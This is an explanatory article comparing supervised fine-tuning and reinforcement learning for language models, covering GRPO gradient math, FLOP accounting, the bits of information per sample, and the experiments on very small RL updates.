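# Sample efficiency of supervised training and reinforcement learning, and how efficiency gains raise AI capability

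## What separates supervised training from reinforcement learning?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it in two main ways. In supervised training, they adjust the model to make existing text more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a checker or a second model scores them, and developers adjust the model to make the high-scoring attempts more probable. A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer samples to reach a given performance, and more compute-efficient if it needs less computation. Both kinds of efficiency matter because good text, good tasks and hardware are all scarce.

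Supervised training and reinforcement learning both adjust the model by gradient descent, but they differ in the signal they use. People often call only supervised training "gradient-descent training", which is misleading.

### Tokens, loss and gradients

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them, and together they fix the probability of every possible next token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these next-token probabilities:

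$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The loss measures how poor the predictions were. In supervised training, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, summed over positions. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

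The gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new data. Pretraining (predicting a very large body of text) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on a smaller set of example answers) use the same loss, as *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, and differ only in the text used.

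### The two updates

For a prompt $q$ with a correct answer $y$, supervised training follows

$$g_{\text{sup}} = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$, the "policy", is RL's name for the model. Each correct token becomes more probable.

RL trains a model with a reward, which may come from a unit test or an answer checker, instead of a correct token whose probability can be raised. A unit test can't be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. Lambert explains the standard solution, which is to maximise the expected reward, $\sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\,R(o)$, summed over all possible attempts $o$. Changing the parameters changes the probability of each attempt but not its reward. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient equals the average of $R(o)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o)$ over the model's own attempts, and a developer can estimate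 that average from a handful of rollouts (complete attempts, from prompt to final answer).

The estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the attempt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL method, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt and takes their average reward $\bar r$ as the baseline:

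$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

The inner sum is the supervised one, with the model's own tokens $o_{i,t}$ in place of the correct ones. The factor $r_i - \bar r$, the advantage, can be negative, and then the tokens of that rollout become less probable. (The original GRPO also divides by the rollout's length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it limits how far one update can go.)

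### One prompt, four rollouts

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 3?", every answer is one token, and the model gives probability 0.25 to "51", 0.5 to "41" and 0.25 to "54". The model computes a score for each token, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Supervised training supplies the answer "51". The gradient raises the score of "51" by 1 minus its probability, or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers the score of each wrong token by that token's probability, so "41" gets −0.5 and "54" gets −0.25.

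Suppose GRPO draws four rollouts, "51", "41", "54" and "41", with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 gives the successful rollout a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Averaged over the group, the push on the scores is +0.1875 for "51", −0.125 for "41", which was drawn twice, and −0.0625 for "54".

The gradient points in the same direction as before and is exactly a quarter of the size. A quarter is the pass rate, the probability that one rollout succeeds. Supervised training maximises $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer, while RL maximises $p$, whose gradient is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The ratio is exactly a quarter here only because the four draws happen to be in proportion to the model's probabilities. With a pass rate of 0.25, all four rollouts fail about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), in which case every weight is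 zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A gradient four times as large does not mean learning four times as fast, because common optimisers rescale gradients before each step.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes the same relation in reverse, treating SFT as RL with a reward for reproducing the expert's answer exactly, multiplied by one over the probability the model gives that answer. The paper attributes SFT's weaker generalization to this multiplier, which becomes very large when the expert's answer is improbable. The multiplier also lets supervised training move a model towards answers it would almost never have sampled.

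Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights again. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation for $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts as $\sqrt{(k/N)(1-k/N)}$. For one success in four, this is 0.433, and the weights become +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is zero and the normalized advantage is undefined, so *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis.

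*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, says that the division has the side effect of inflating the weights on prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. In a group of eight that splits 7–1, the odd rollout out has a weight of 2.65, against 1 for each rollout in a 4–4 split. The average weight across the group is still smaller in the 7–1 case, 0.66 against 1, so this concern fits the odd rollout better than the prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. The resulting method differs only by a constant factor from the older one of comparing each rollout with the average of the others, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

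The methods differ more on real answers, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Supervised training has a separate target at every position. GRPO with a reward at the end applies one number to the whole rollout, so if a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake fails, training makes all ten steps less probable.

### On-policy and off-policy data

*DeepSeekMath* describes several training methods with one formula, in which the methods can differ in where the tokens come from and how much weight each token gets. SFT takes tokens from a fixed dataset and gives them all a weight of 1. Rejection sampling takes tokens from the model's own answers and gives them a weight of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO uses the advantage as the weight. Later papers describe SFT in a similar way. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes its weight as static and uniform,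 and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) calls it an off-policy algorithm whose advantage is always 1.

On-policy data are rollouts from the model in its current state. Off-policy data come from people, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. A known weakness of training on off-policy text is that errors compound, as *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains. A model that has only imitated a teacher hasn't practised continuing from mistakes the teacher avoids. If it makes one early on, it drifts with every token further from what the teacher would write.

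*DeepSeekMath* varies the source of the training samples and the weight given to each sample more or less separately, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection sampling from the current model did about as well as rejection sampling from the frozen starting model at first, and clearly better later, once the two models had diverged. Both runs weighted samples the same way, so the gain came from fresh data. GRPO then beat rejection sampling from the current model, but the reason is less clear because GRPO both penalised wrong answers and used graded scores from a learned reward model instead of a plain correctness check.

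A developer can train on the same SFT dataset several times, but RL rollouts are harder to reuse. The RL gradient is an average over the current model's attempts, and each update makes the model a little different from the one that produced the rollouts. PPO and GRPO correct for this difference by reweighting tokens and capping the correction. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch of rollouts as common practice.

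### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and teaches general language and knowledge. Mid-training continues it on selected material such as code or medical text. SFT then teaches the format of an answer and some basic skills. RL comes after these stages because it can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces. In classical RL, by contrast, the policy starts from random parameters.

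The amounts of SFT and RL data in published recipes have shifted over time. In Lambert's account, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 SFT examples and then RL on 31,000 prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the institute Ai2, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and RL on only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 alternated between the two methods, starting with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then RL until the scores levelled off, then SFT on about 800,000 samples (mostly filtered from the RL model's own output), and finally more RL. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models with SFT and RL and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's own rollouts.

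### Compute per token

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed in training. For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass, which computes the probabilities, takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice that, so supervised training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token. This assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those.

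RL has to generate tokens before it can train on them. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put GRPO's compute at $10N$: $2N$ to generate the tokens, $2N$ to recompute their probabilities and $6N$ for the update. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also arrives at $10N$, but its second $2N$ is for a frozen reference model that keeps the trained model from drifting. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes neither the recomputation nor the reference model, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only the update.

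| Study | Generate | Recompute | Reference model | Update | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2N | 2N | – | 6N | 10N |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 2N | – | 2N | 6N | 10N |
| *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* | 2N | – | – | 6N | 8N |
| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | – | – | – | 6N | 6N |

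Two papers can report FLOP totals for the same RL run that differ by two thirds. The same number of FLOP can also take different amounts of time and money, because generation produces tokens one at a time and often leaves hardware partly idle, while scoring a finished text runs in parallel.

### Samples, FLOP and bits

Calling one method "more efficient" than another can mean that it needs fewer samples to reach a given score, that it needs fewer FLOP to do so, or that its training signal carries more bits of information. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is.

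"Sample" has no fixed meaning. Pretraining studies count tokens, because every token has its own term in the loss. SFT studies count examples, because someone has to write or buy each one. In RL on language models, the natural unit is the rollout, which receives one reward, though some papers count prompts. Research on games and control counts frames or environment steps, because each step can bring its own reward. In CartPole, a standard test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up.

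The choice of what to count as a sample can reverse the ranking of the two methods. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* reports a training run in which SFT made three passes over 46,000 examples and RL took 50 steps of 128 prompts, with 8 rollouts per prompt. If each SFT example is counted once, RL used fewer samples than SFT when counted by prompts (6,400) but more when counted by rollouts (51,200).

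| Unit | SFT stage | RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (distinct for SFT, processed for RL) | 46,000 | 6,400 |
| Distinct answers | 46,000 | 51,200 |
| Answers processed, repeats included | 138,000 | 51,200 |
| FLOP | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 1.20 × 10¹⁹ |

RL used more distinct answers than SFT, but SFT used more by every other measure in the table. Because the two were successive stages of one pipeline and weren't competing for the same score, the table shows how much each stage used, not how efficient it was. Any comparison between methods has the same ambiguity, since which one uses more can depend on what is counted.

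On-policy distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher model for every token, as Liu and colleagues stress. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, a pairing they tested, GRPO uses 17 billion FLOP per token and distillation uses 81 billion. Even if distillation needed only a quarter as many tokens as GRPO, it would still use more compute.

Even when efficiency is measured in FLOP, the result depends on which computation is counted. Thinking Machines estimated that on-policy distillation takes about 9 times less compute than further SFT on a teacher's answers if those answers already exist, and about 30 times less if the teacher's compute for generating them is included. It extrapolated the SFT figure from 400,000 prompts to an estimated 2 million.

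## How much can a model learn from one sample?

In autumn 2025, two writers argued that RL gives a model far less information per unit of compute than pretraining does: the philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Patel split information per unit of compute into two factors:

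$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

RL gets few samples per FLOP because each sample is a whole rollout, often tens of thousands of tokens long. Patel added that RL usually also gets few bits of information from each sample.

### Bits per sample

In information theory, the less probable an outcome is, the more information it carries. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits, and a certain outcome carries none.

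Suppose the answer to a prompt is a single token and the model's pass rate is $p$. Supervised training reveals the right token, to which the model had given probability $p$, and this carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. RL reveals only whether the model's own answer was right. Averaged over success and failure, this carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity, the binary entropy, peaks at 1 bit when the pass rate is 50%. It falls towards zero at both ends, because a model that almost always fails learns little from failing again, and the same goes for success.

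| Pass rate | Revealed answer, $-\log_2 p$ | Pass/fail reward, $H(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row, where the revealed answer provides about 90,000 times as much information as the reward.

Patel argued that models spend most of training at low pass rates, because each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute. Scaling laws don't establish that premise, since they relate compute to loss, not pass rate. RL on language models also starts after pretraining, which has already made many tasks solvable. But prompts with very low pass rates are still common. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 problems from a mathematics dataset used for RL. A model with 1.5 billion parameters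 never solved about 34% of the problems, and one with 7 billion never solved about 26%.

### Bits per FLOP

Ord estimated the information in each token of pretraining. If a model knows nothing about a text, the next token could be any of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, and revealing it carries about 16 bits. Once the model knows how common each token is, the information falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the model can also use the context, and Ord's estimate is about 3 bits.

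For RL, Ord based his estimate on rollout lengths. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. At those lengths, a pass/fail reward provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed a million output tokens per attempt. He had less evidence for this figure. The evaluation organisation METR had let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, but that count included input. Long rollouts have since become common, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes them as often hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

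Ord says that RL reduces the available information by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. At 3 bits per token, however, his two rollout lengths give factors of 30,000 and 3 million, and a factor of only 1,000 would imply rollouts of about 330 tokens. His range is best treated as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

These ratios are per token, and an RL token also takes more compute than a supervised one. The table shows the case of a model with $N$ = 4 billion parameters and rollouts of 10,000 tokens, using the $6N$ and $10N$ FLOP per token from the previous section.

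| | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tokens per sample | 1 | 10,000 |
| FLOP per sample | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bits per sample | 3 | 1 (at most) |
| Bits per FLOP | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The gap is a factor of 50,000. The size of the model cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{gap} = \frac{10}{6} \times \frac{b\,L}{H(p)}$$

with $b$ the bits per pretraining token and $L$ the rollout length. Counting $8N$ FLOP per RL token instead of $10N$ lowers the gap to 40,000. The value of $b$ matters more: Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a typical loss of about 1 bit per token for language-model datasets, and with that figure the gap is about 17,000. A pass rate of 1% instead of 50% pushes it the other way, to about 620,000.

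Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. He assumed it had 10¹² parameters, which take up 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which leaves room for 3 bits per token. But this counts the full storage size of each parameter, about 30 bits, and Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks could store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could retain only 0.2 bits per token, and the gap in the worked case would shrink fifteenfold, to about 3,300, even if RL retained everything its rewards supplied.

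A constant gap makes RL less efficient at every level of performance, but it doesn't by itself make the returns to RL diminish faster. Ord's estimates of how RL scales with compute are therefore a separate issue.

### Noise at low pass rates

Rare successes also make the RL gradient noisy. Suppose the pass rate is 1% and GRPO draws 16 rollouts per prompt. All 16 fail about 85% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the gradient. When at least one succeeds, there is exactly one success 93% of the time. That rollout gets a weight of +0.94 and each failure gets −0.06 (without the division by the standard deviation). Training therefore makes every token of the successful rollout more probable, including any false starts and lucky guesses. The gradient is correct on average, but a single prompt usually contributes either nothing or a large update based on one success.

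Entropy is an average, so it doesn't show how unevenly information is spread across rollouts. At a pass rate of 1%, a rollout provides 0.08 bits on average, but a success provides 6.6 bits. The 1% of rollouts that succeed therefore provide 82% of the expected information.

The share of groups that give no gradient depends strongly on the pass rate. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the chance that 16 rollouts all fail as 18.5% at a pass rate of 10%, 2.8% at 20% and 0.33% at 30%. A model's pass rate can also become very low during training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a model trained for 5.8 passes over its SFT data had a pass rate of 2% after 200 steps of RL. At that rate, about 85% of groups of 8 rollouts would contain only failures and give no gradient.

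Zhang and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance around it. For pass rates below 25% or above 75%, they derive the bound

$$\text{SNR} < 4N_r\,p(1-p)$$

where $N_r$ is the number of rollouts per prompt. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is below 0.64. Their guarantee that a step improves the model requires a ratio above 1, so it says nothing in this case. Real batches average over many prompts, which reduces the noise. The result is also provisional, because in September 2025 the authors added a note that they were investigating an issue in the preprint. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO: the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes in the group, and with a single success there is nothing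 to average.

Developers can change how strongly a rare success counts. The previous section showed that the RL gradient is $p$ times the supervised one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the supervised gradient as a sum over all $k$:

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Here pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Ordinary RL keeps only the term for $k = 1$. At a pass rate of 1%, the full sum is 100 times as large as that term, and the sum of the first 16 terms is about 15 times as large. Including more terms shifts training towards hard prompts but adds no information about which answers are right.

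Another option is to change the pass rate itself. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts some rollouts partway through an earlier attempt. On tasks the model mostly fails, it continues from the opening of a successful attempt, and on tasks it mostly passes, it continues from the opening of a failed one. Both move the pass rate towards 50%. On a benchmark of repairs to real software, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in 173 hours instead of 268. Part of the time saved came from not generating the replayed openings.

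The size of the effect is plausible, because moving a group from one success in eight to four in eight raises its entropy from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, which less than doubles the information. Low pass rates were only part of the problem. In a mathematics experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, helping only on the hard tasks gave a speed-up of 1.13 times, while adjusting both hard and easy tasks gave 1.92 times.

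### Comparing like with like

Patel's two formulas measure different things. $-\log_2 p$ is the surprise of one outcome, while $H(p)$ is the average surprise over both outcomes. The mismatch is clearest at high pass rates. At 90%, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the revealed answer and 0.47 bits for the reward. But a mark of "right" or "wrong" can't carry more information than the right answer, because anyone who has the right answer can work out the mark.

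A fair comparison averages both. Suppose the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that an answer with probability $p_j$ turns out to be right a fraction $p_j$ of the time. The average information is then

$$\text{label: } -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } \sum_j p_j\,H(p_j)$$

The reward formula follows because the model gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$, and the reward then indicates whether that answer was right. In the earlier example, the model gave probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to three possible values of 17 × 3, so the label carries 1.5 bits on average and the reward carries 0.91 bits.

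The label carries more information than the reward only when the model fails, because a success identifies the right answer just as the label does, while a failure rules out only one answer. If there are only two possible answers, a failure also identifies the right one, so the label and the reward carry the same information at every pass rate. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 1%. By Patel's formulas, the reward carries 0.08 bits and the label 6.6. But the model almost always gives the wrong answer, and because it was 99% sure of that answer, learning that it was wrong provides 6.6 bits. GRPO would usually not use this information, because most groups would contain only failures.

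The low end of Patel's table still holds when there are many possible answers. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, the fair averages are exactly the 16.6 and 0.00018 bits in the top row. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tested this kind of case with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise one random value out of $N$. In theory, supervised training needs a fixed number of episodes while RL needs a number that grows with $N$, and the post reports that this prediction held. But the correction shows that RL does not become the more informative method above a pass rate of 50%.

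The rule that a reward never carries more information than the label applies only when there is a single right answer. If many different programs would pass the same tests, one example program doesn't show whether the model's own attempt would pass, so a reward on that attempt can add information that the example lacks.

### Ceilings and amounts learned

Even with the correction, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from a sample. Thinking Machines derives the limit for RL from the form of the update, which multiplies a vector by the advantage. The vector can have billions of entries, but it depends only on the model and the tokens it sampled. All the update's information about the reward function therefore comes from the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, it carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, and it carries none if the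 model never succeeds.

By this count, a whole RL run supplies very little information. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 made without SFT, was trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which supplied less than 0.7 megabytes.

Thinking Machines tested the idea indirectly with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. In RL, training even the smallest matrices worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, small matrices fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. This fits the claim that RL gives the model little information to store. It doesn't confirm that the amount is 1 bit per rollout, because the smallest matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, far more than needed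 to store 320,000 bits.

The figure for pretraining is also an upper bound, because training cannot remove all of the surprise in a text. No model can predict a stranger's favourite colour, for example, but the token that reveals it still counts towards the 3 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from ordinary training logs, how much generalisable information a model gains from fine-tuning. Results from its toy models suggest that the gain is small when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, and large when the ability is new. A long SFT example may therefore teach a model much less than its token count suggests.

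Ord acknowledges that training may not reach either ceiling. He replies that pretraining would fall below the ceiling for RL on the longest tasks only if it taught less than 1 bit per million tokens. This is unlikely given the sizes of frontier models, which would then hold less than 1 bit of real information per 100,000 parameters. His argument holds even at 2 bits per parameter.

### Raising the ceiling

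A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. In the worked example, a 4-bit reward would reduce the gap from a factor of 50,000 to 12,500. Closing the gap would take 50,000 bits per rollout, or 5 bits per token.

Sampling several rollouts per prompt raises the limit on how much a model can learn from that prompt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) puts the limit at $k$ bits for $k$ pass/fail rollouts. The limit is lower if the task has only one right answer, because rollouts that reach the same answer get the same reward. If $k$ rollouts produce $M$ distinct answers, either one of those answers is right or none is, so there are $M+1$ possible results and at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. Eight rollouts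 with eight different answers carry at most 3.2 bits in total, or 0.4 bits each. Extra rollouts therefore increase the information per prompt but not per FLOP, since compute grows at least as fast as the information.

A model can learn more from one sample when the feedback is richer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model receives a written critique of its first attempt and tries again. Training then uses the second attempts to improve the first ones, so that the model no longer needs the critique. A critique can show where an attempt went wrong, which a pass/fail reward can't. On-policy distillation gives even more detailed feedback by scoring every token. Thinking Machines notes that the limit of about 1 bit per rollout may apply only to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. A model could learn much more from the same rollout if the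 RL method trained it to predict what it will observe.

### The value of a bit

A count of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Ord notes that whether an attempt succeeds or fails is nearly always relevant to the task, while much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little value.

Morris and colleagues provide some evidence that the bits in a reward are unusually relevant. They froze the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The RL run processed about 90,000 rollouts, so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the update can hold only 208. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper also lists an untrained score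 of 88% for the same model, taken from other work.

Their explanation is that SFT doesn't show the model which features of an example matter, so the model has to store all of them. In RL, the features that lead to success repeatedly appear with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many rollouts. The experiment supports this explanation of how much storage each method needs, but it doesn't measure how many samples each needs. Its SFT examples were also off-policy, which may have put SFT at a disadvantage.

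One bit can also settle more than one question. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) defines leverage as the uncertainty an answer removes, summed over all questions, divided by the information received. In its simplest example, a rule assigns either 0 or 1 to each of two questions. If all four possible rules are equally likely, the answer to one question carries 1 bit and settles only that question. If the learner already knows that the two answers differ, the same bit settles both questions and removes 2 bits of uncertainty, so the leverage is 2. A pretrained model has a lot of prior knowledge about how answers are related, so a few bits could improve its performance on many tasks. The analysis covers idealised learners that eliminate wrong rules exactly, so it shows that this is possible but not how far RL on language models achieves it.

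RL has still improved language models quickly, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* calls puzzling. Ord's best guess is that the lack of information limits how broadly a model learns rather than how good it gets at the tasks it trains on. He points to DeepMind's agents for Atari games, which became superhuman at individual games, although training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord gives no measurements of breadth in language models, but if he is right, then as developers shift from pretraining to RL, new models should show fewer abilities that nobody trained them for.

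## Why does reinforcement learning improve language models so quickly?

Within a few hundred to a few thousand update steps, RL can take a pretrained language model from barely managing a task to completing it almost every time. Sometimes ten steps bring a clear gain. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, called this puzzling in a July 2026 essay, because ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. He concludes that RL on a pretrained model is far more sample-efficient than pretraining, even though it supplies far fewer bits of information per token.

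Whether he is right depends on the unit, because one RL step can involve thousands of rollouts. The table shows a run with 512 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout.

| | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 4,096 | 409,600 |
| Generated tokens | 41 million | 4.1 billion |
| Information in pass/fail rewards (at most) | 4,096 bits | 409,600 bits |

The rewards from 100 steps supply at most 51 kilobytes of information, which is very little. The run involves 4.1 billion tokens, which is fairly large but only 0.04% of the 10 trillion that Ord assumed for GPT-4's pretraining.

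A bigger problem with comparing RL to pretraining is that they start from different points. Pretraining starts from random parameters and has to teach the model everything, while RL starts from the pretrained model and aims at a few tasks. Part of RL's speed is therefore due to pretraining. Comparing RL with SFT on the same pretrained model is fairer.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

Millidge's explanation starts from a point that Ord also makes, that nearly all the information in a reward concerns the task. When a model is instead trained with supervision on a worked solution to a geometry problem, the loss includes a term for the choice between "so" and "therefore" as well as one for the choice between adding and multiplying. Most of what the model learns from the text has little to do with solving the problem.

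Millidge also suggests why the gains come suddenly. During pretraining, noise in the gradient eventually hides the finer details that the model could still learn, and progress slows. RL provides a clearer signal for one kind of task, so the model improves quickly on that kind of task until it reaches a new plateau. He compares this with reducing the step size late in pretraining, which lowers the noise and makes the loss drop within hundreds to thousands of steps.

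This part is conjecture. Millidge labels the essay speculative, and it contains no measurements of signal and noise in either kind of training. The gradient can also be noisy even when the bits are relevant. As the previous section showed, the RL gradient is very noisy at low pass rates, and Millidge accepts that the reward signal can have high variance.

His main evidence is that repeated rounds of SFT on a model's own successful rollouts usually work less well than RL. Since the data are similar, he infers that RL's advantage comes from its objective. But the formulas in the first section suggest a narrower conclusion, because SFT on fresh, correct rollouts is rejection sampling, and for any one prompt its average update points in the same direction as GRPO's (leaving aside GRPO's limits on update size).

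The remaining differences between GRPO and SFT on filtered rollouts are that GRPO's baseline reduces noise, the two methods weight easy and hard prompts differently, and SFT may train on older rollouts because a round can take many steps on the same set. Both methods have the relevance that Millidge describes, since it comes from the checker that selects which rollouts to reinforce.

### Very small updates

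If RL needs to supply only a few bits, a very small change to the model should be enough. The 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this prediction. When they trained 120 parameters instead of 13, RL's lead over SFT on GSM8K grew, with RL reaching 95% and SFT 84%. They estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL.

They also ran RL on about 8,500 harder mathematics problems and averaged the model's scores over six benchmarks.

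| Parameters trained | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The shares are approximate, because the first and last scores come from another paper. Still, 13 numbers are too few to store methods for solving competition problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

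The result varied between model families. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. One possible reason is that Qwen models saw similar problems during pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that such small updates would be enough for other work, such as writing or long tasks with software tools.

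### A single training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the number of problems instead of the number of parameters. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one geometry problem. This raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

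The model saw only one prompt but attempted it many times. Each step used 128 copies of the prompt with 8 rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts. The geometry run reached its best MATH500 score after 1,940 steps, which is about 2 million rollouts. It was extremely sample-efficient in terms of prompts, but it used nearly five times as many rollouts as the 100-step run above.

In another problem that worked about as well, the last step in finding a wind speed is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The untrained model usually got everything before that step right, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. The dataset's answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The model scored 74.8% on MATH500 after being rewarded for 12.8 and 73.4% after being rewarded for 12.7, so the gain can't have come from learning the right answer to this problem.

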